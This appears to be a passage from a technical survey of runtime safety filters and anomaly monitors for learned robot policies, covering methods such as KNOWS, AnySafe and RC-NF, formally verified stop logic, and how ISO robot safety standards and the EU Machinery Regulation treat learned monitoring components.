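Filters like AEGIS are usually part of a system with two loops. Li and colleagues describe a fast loop that corrects movements and a slow loop, running about once per second, in which a VLM watches the task and a language model turns instructions into formal rules. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Model Already Knows* that these filters often run their VLM only at the start of an episode, so they can't follow an obstacle that moves afterward.

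The KNOWS filter tracks every object at every step and keeps the robot's hand away from all of them except the one the robot is trying to grasp. It identifies that object from the policy's internal signals. Attention heads are the parts of the network that weight different regions of the image, and in the policy π0.5, one head consistently gives the most weight to the object the robot is approaching. If this signal is unclear, KNOWS keeps the hand away from every object, and if no safe movement exists, it triggers an emergency stop.

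Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter modeled on AEGIS. This filter got the obstacle's exact position from the simulator once, at the start. The figures are averages over four sets of tasks, calculated from the published results.

| | No filter | Obstacle located once | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacle | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Collisions, moving obstacle | 76% | 71% | 27% |
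| Task completed without a collision, moving obstacle | 21% | 26% | 56% |

When the obstacle moved, the filter that located it only once was hardly better than no filter. The obstacles moved for 1.5 seconds and more slowly than the arm, so a filter using their current positions had a fair chance of avoiding them. KNOWS takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available, and spends most of that time locating the objects.

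KNOWS still allowed collisions in more than a quarter of the rollouts. It too protects only the hand, and depends on the object tracker. Because Park and colleagues simplified the mathematical condition, they describe their margin as practical rather than as a formal guarantee.

### Filters for rules without coordinates

*AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), lets a user specify a rule such as "don't sweep the chocolates into that corner" with a picture of the forbidden result. A distance between ellipsoids can't express such a rule. Like Embedding Temporal Logic, *AnySafe* compares embeddings, but it also predicts whether the robot will still be able to avoid the forbidden result.

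For this, its world model predicts the next embedding $z'$ from the current embedding $z$ and a movement $a$. Let $\ell(z)$ be a margin that gets smaller as the scene becomes more similar to the forbidden picture. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}.$$

$V(z)$ is the smallest margin from now on if the robot does its best to avoid the forbidden result. If $V(z)$ is too low, the robot can no longer avoid that result, even if the scene still looks harmless. The filter is a Simplex switch that works from images. At every step, it predicts the state that the proposed movement would lead to. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the movement. Otherwise, a fallback policy learned along with $V$ chooses a movement that leads away from the danger.

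The threshold comes from conformal calibration on pairs of images that people would count as showing the same failure. The calibration limits how often the system fails to recognize a forbidden scene, but not how often $V$ is wrong about the future. Agrawal and colleagues assume that $V$'s prediction errors are small.

In a simple simulation of a car, the fallback policy avoided the forbidden region from 92.4% of 250 starting states in which avoiding it was possible. A filter trained for one fixed region reached 90.8%, so being able to change the forbidden region did not lower the success rate. The fallback policy still failed from about one in 13 of these states.

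Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm by replaying 30 recordings in which a person had swept small objects toward a forbidden region. With the filter on, the objects seem to have come closer than allowed in fewer than 2% of the recorded moments. Because the movements came from a person, the test doesn't show how a VLA would react to the corrections. The picture of what is forbidden also has to resemble the images used to train the world model. A user could therefore forbid a new corner of the same table, but not an accident that is missing from those images.

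### Going back and planning again

A filter can keep the robot from hitting a glass, but it can't help if the jar has slipped out of the gripper. RC-NF, the anomaly monitor that reacts in 87 milliseconds, starts a recovery in such cases. It tracks the outlines of the relevant objects and the robot's joint positions, and calculates how likely their combined movement would be in a normal run of the task. Finding the outlines takes 50 of the 87 milliseconds. In simulation, RC-NF had an average AUROC of 0.93 on mistakes that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced deliberately, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5.

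The response to an alarm depends on whether the instruction still fits the scene. If it does, the arm moves back toward its starting position until the suspicion score is normal again, and then the policy resumes. If the scene has changed too much, a person or a language model makes a new plan. The score doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the system normally moves the arm back first and asks for a new plan only if that doesn't help.

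Zhou, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated both responses on a real arm using π0 to put a ball into an open drawer. When someone took the ball out of the gripper and put it on the table, π0 alone kept moving toward the drawer with an empty gripper. With the monitor, the arm moved back and π0 tried again. When the drawer closed partway through the task, the robot paused and switched to a new plan that began with opening the drawer.

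These are individual demonstrations, and the paper gives no recovery rate. The 87 milliseconds cover only detection, and making a new plan takes additional time that depends on the person or model doing it. The real-robot trials of RoboMonitor and Guardian described earlier are better evidence that recovery can work, but they are too small to show how often it would work in a home.

Returning the arm to its starting position helps with drift, because that position is common in the policy's training data. It doesn't undo changes to the kitchen, such as spilled juice, and moving back quickly with a full glass could cause a second spill. If the policy picked the wrong jar because it misjudged the image, it may well pick the same jar again. The program therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, after which it should ask a person for help.

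### What a proof about the response covers

The program that chooses among these responses can itself contain errors. In *LEANSAFEHRC*, Rashid (2026) wrote such a program for robots that work beside people and proved properties of it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs apply to the program that runs, which rules out errors introduced by implementing a verified design separately.

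At every step, the program receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, the robot's mode and any emergency signal. It assigns one of four risk levels and chooses the mildest response permitted at that level:

| Risk level | Permitted responses | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | any | continue |
| Warning | slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | slow down |
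| Danger | protective stop, emergency stop | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency stop | emergency stop |

Rashid proves that the chosen response is always permitted, that the robot continues unhindered only if the risk level is "safe", and that no milder response would be permitted. The proofs cover every possible input, which testing could not do. The results aren't deep, since they only show that the last column of the table agrees with the middle one. But if a later change to the program broke one of these properties, the proof would fail and the programmer would find out at once.

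The proofs do not show that the input is correct. Suppose the robot has to slow down within 1 m of a person and stop within 50 cm. If a person is 40 cm away but the depth camera measures 60 cm, the program slows the robot when it should stop it, because slowing is provably the right response to 60 cm. If the camera misses the person and nothing else is wrong, the program provably continues at full speed. Rashid does not address sensing and has so far run the program on seven made-up situations, not on a robot. An engineer could make the program more cautious by subtracting a calibrated allowance from the measured distance, as Hoxha and colleagues do with their estimated margins, but it would then be only as reliable as the calibration.

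The table of permitted responses is also an assumption. It allows an emergency stop at every risk level, even though stopping can do harm when a humanoid is in mid-step or an arm is holding a tipped bottle. The proofs would still hold in those cases. The program also judges each moment separately, and the published theorems don't establish that a stopped robot stays stopped until someone resets it.

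The contact force input can partly make up for a camera that misses a person. A high force raises the risk level to "danger" even when the reported distance is safe, so the robot would still stop, but only after touching the person.

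## Do the safety standards for robots accept learned monitors?

In a factory, sensors and controllers of certified reliability usually supply the distances, speeds and forces that a program like Rashid's needs. They can stop a robot whatever movement its policy outputs. International guidance already describes learned components in that role, but the detailed rules for approving them are still drafts.

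### Protection that doesn't depend on the policy

In a conventional protective function, a sensor measures something simple, such as whether a person has crossed a light beam or how fast a joint is turning. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the policy, compares the reading with a fixed limit and stops the motors if necessary. If a VLA commands the gripper to move at 1 m/s where the limit is 0.25 m/s, the safety controller can stop the gripper without using the instruction or a camera image.

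ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, lists such functions and the reliability that each should have. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the responsible ISO committee, gives these examples from the 2025 edition:

| Function | Effect | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | ends all hazardous movement when someone presses a button | PL c |
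| Protective stop | ends hazardous movement when a device such as a light curtain triggers | PL d |
| Reduced speed | keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d |

All three are mandatory. A designer can depart from the default levels only after a more thorough risk assessment. The standard also has a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only PL b.

For robots that work without a fence, the 2025 edition includes rules that used to be in a separate document. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press, with different limits for clamping a hand and pushing an arm aside.

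The United States has adopted the standard as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). In the EU it became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

### What the levels mean in failures per hour

The performance levels (PL) come from ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts the worst rate in each range into years of continuous operation.

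| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in at least |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily is a nuisance but counts as a safe failure.

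The earlier edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d and a structure that keeps working after any single fault, which in practice means two channels. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with specialists at a maker of robot controls, the draft of the new edition would also allow a simpler structure if it had fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 258 years.

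Engineers calculate a safety controller's failure rate instead of testing the controller for 258 years. They use the known failure rates of its parts, the redundancy between them and the share of faults that its self-tests detect. Field experience accumulates too slowly to replace this calculation. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoids have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if a protective function had no dangerous failures in all that time, we could be 95% confident only that it has a dangerous failure less than once in about 22,000 hours, which corresponds to PL a. Demonstrating PL d this way would take three million hours.

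### Why a monitor's error rate is a different quantity

Learned monitors' error rates are shares of rollouts or moments, so converting them to failures per hour requires knowing how often danger arises. If a robot gets into one dangerous situation per hour and its monitor misses 10% of them, people face a missed danger every ten hours on average. The better of Hoxha and colleagues' two monitors certified about 10% of unsafe moments as safe in its harder traffic test. A PL d function might break once in a million hours. If someone repairs it after the first danger it misses, such faults cause at most one missed danger in a million hours. To match that, a learned monitor could miss at most one danger in a million, and a tester would need about three million dangerous situations without a miss to show it.

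Even this calculation compares two different kinds of failure. The hourly figure covers faults in the equipment, not dangers that working equipment can't sense, such as a person leaning over a laser scanner whose beam runs at ankle height. Engineers know where the beam is and can mount the scanner accordingly. A learned monitor can also be wrong while its hardware is working, but nobody can identify in advance all the scenes in which that will happen.

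Conformal calibration doesn't close this gap, because monitors mostly use it to limit false alarms. Under ISO 13849's definition, false alarms are safe failures and missed detections are dangerous ones.

### Robots that balance, and robots at home

The robot that closes jars in a kitchen falls under ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and professional use, rather than ISO 10218. The scope of ISO 10218 Part 1, *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final-draft stage.

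Humanoids in factories are another gap in the standards. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap by covering machines that need active control to stay upright. By June 2026 it had reached consultation on a committee draft, a fairly early stage. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, describes a three-year schedule from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028.

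Humanoid robots are being shipped before the international standards for them are finished. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (December 2026) cited a projection of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments for the year and described the standards as still in development. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) had called stability the critical bottleneck because it is where the industry most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft guideline from China's industry ministry aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects.

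ISO 25785-1 won't cover homes either. It also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal, so it won't include requirements for how a humanoid should avoid spilling them.

### Learned components inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes two arrangements and gives guidance on both. In one, a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as when a light curtain surrounds a robot that runs a VLA. In the other, AI is part of the safety function itself, as when a camera system uses AI to detect people and trigger the stop. Because the document is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a product against.

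A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, an account of a 2026 robotics conference, developers would analyze new kinds of fault, such as gaps in the training data. They would also measure performance statistically on representative data, with stated confidence levels. An "AI monitor" would then check for declining performance during operation. One part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

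This could give runtime monitors a recognized place in a safety argument. But the AI monitor checks whether a component such as a person detector still works as well as it did in testing. It doesn't have to detect task errors such as a crooked lid, so its approval wouldn't extend to a monitor that does.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law has changed faster than the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the older Machinery Directive and explicitly includes software among safety components. It applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the first printed version gave the date as 14 January, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the latest amendment confirms the corrected date.

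Under EU law, most machinery manufacturers can assess their own products, but an independent body has to be involved for six categories. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, includes in these categories safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The sixth category covers machinery with such systems built in, so a robot maker can't avoid the independent assessment by developing the monitor itself.

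The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. None of the 38 definitions in Article 3 of the Regulation covers it. An industry blog, Cristal Standards (2025), describes a broad reading that counts training itself as evolution, so a network with frozen weights also qualifies. The safety requirements offer some support for a narrower reading. Under them, manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior over its life, which suggests a system that keeps changing after its sale. On the narrower reading, a frozen probe that reads a policy's activations might be exempt from compulsory outside assessment even if it performed a safety function.

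Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, which adjusts its threshold and refits part of its network after each rollout, would count as self-evolving on either reading. The European Union's requirements also forbid changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A threshold that rises after false alarms makes the monitor less sensitive, so the manufacturer would have to show that this can't endanger anyone, perhaps by fixing an upper limit for the threshold in advance.

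Machines with self-evolving behavior must also stay within their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data stay available for a year. A runtime monitor could meet the recording duty fairly easily by storing its scores and alarms. Limiting the movement space is also routine, since it requires only the joint positions. Keeping a general-purpose robot within its defined task is harder, because a conventional position limit can't distinguish shelving the right jar from shelving the wrong one.

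The latest amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), stops the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from a French workplace-safety body, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and IBF Solutions gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for them to apply. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for up to 18 months.

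The amendment also clarifies what makes an AI system a safety component under the AI Act, and the new machinery requirements will depend on that definition. A system counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only improves performance or checks quality in ways unrelated to safety. A network that detects whether the jar has reached the shelf is therefore a quality check. If the manufacturer uses the same network to stop the robot from letting go of a jar above someone's foot, it performs a safety function.

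The Regulation may not cover some robots. It excludes machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably includes many of the physical robot arms in the experiments discussed so far. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's low-voltage rules, and it isn't clear whether a home humanoid would count as one.

### What makers of robots describe

Agility's commercial humanoid, Digit, combines learned control with conventional safety functions. NVIDIA, which supplies its computers, describes a whole-body controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists only conventional protective functions: a powered stop followed by a power cut, an emergency button, a safety controller at PL d and a protected communication link. Earlier versions of Digit also had to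 work behind barriers.

The new Digit 5 can work without barriers, so it has to detect people itself. According to McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's plans, the robot must first distinguish an approaching person from a stone pillar, which a light beam can't do. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby and can then stop or sit down. NVIDIA and Agility plan to have the software and AI components inspected against ISO 13849, TR 5469 and the general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, before final certification by a third party. If that succeeds, the certified part of a humanoid will include a learned component.

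NVIDIA's safety system, Halos, includes a design in which cameras on warehouse walls track people and vehicles. A monitor checks the camera images for blockages, faults and conditions unlike the training data. A simple program on an isolated safety processor makes the final decision. If the monitor finds a problem, such as dimmed lights, this program reactivates the robot's onboard protection.

In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors mistake the trailer's walls for obstacles and keep stopping it, so the system switches them off while the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But the system relies much more on the learned component here than it would if that component could only trigger extra stops. If the cameras miss a worker and the monitor doesn't detect the error, the forklift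 drives without the protection of its onboard sensors. NVIDIA's description gives no rate for such misses.

All of these functions protect people from a moving machine. NVIDIA's description of Halos includes no check for spills, broken objects or unfinished tasks. A company may well run such checks to improve its service, but a certificate for the stop or the detection of people would not show how well those checks work.

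### Only an addition, or the only way?

The cautious view is that a learned monitor may add to certified protection but never replace any of it. The monitor could slow or stop the robot, but it couldn't raise a speed limit or switch off a sensor. If it missed a hazard, people would be no less protected than they were without it. A false alarm could still do harm whenever stopping is unsafe. Daniele Pucci, who heads the Italian humanoid company Generative Bionics, contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case" in the interview with Robotics & Automation News. His company combines AI with separate safety-critical controls and a skin that senses contact. The forklift example breaks the rule against replacing certified protection, so there is good reason to demand far stronger evidence for it.

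The opposing argument is that the certified functions don't detect some of the harmful mistakes a robot can make. An empty drinking glass that weighs 300 g and has a base 6 cm wide starts to tip when something pushes it with about 0.7 newtons, 12 cm above the counter. The force limit for a clamped hand in ISO/TS 15066, which is now part of ISO 10218, is 140 newtons, so a robot can comply with the limit and still knock glasses off the counter. A speed limit or a light curtain also can't detect that the robot lifted an open jar or put raw chicken on a clean plate. Enforcing a rule about such events requires a program that can recognize them, and outside a carefully arranged workplace that usually means a learned one.

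The two positions are compatible for glasses and jars. A monitor that misses a third of the spills is still useful if someone only has to wipe the counter, and it needs no certificate. The positions conflict when a task rule protects a person, as when a robot carries hot coffee past a child. A force limit doesn't prevent a burn from spilled coffee, and current learned monitors are far less reliable than a PL d function must be.

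The European Union requires a manufacturer to remove the hazard through design first, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and finally warn users about whatever is left. For the coffee, the design options are a cup with a locking lid, a lower serving temperature or a robot that doesn't carry hot drinks at all. A learned monitor comes after these, as protection for the occasional time someone forgets to lock the lid.
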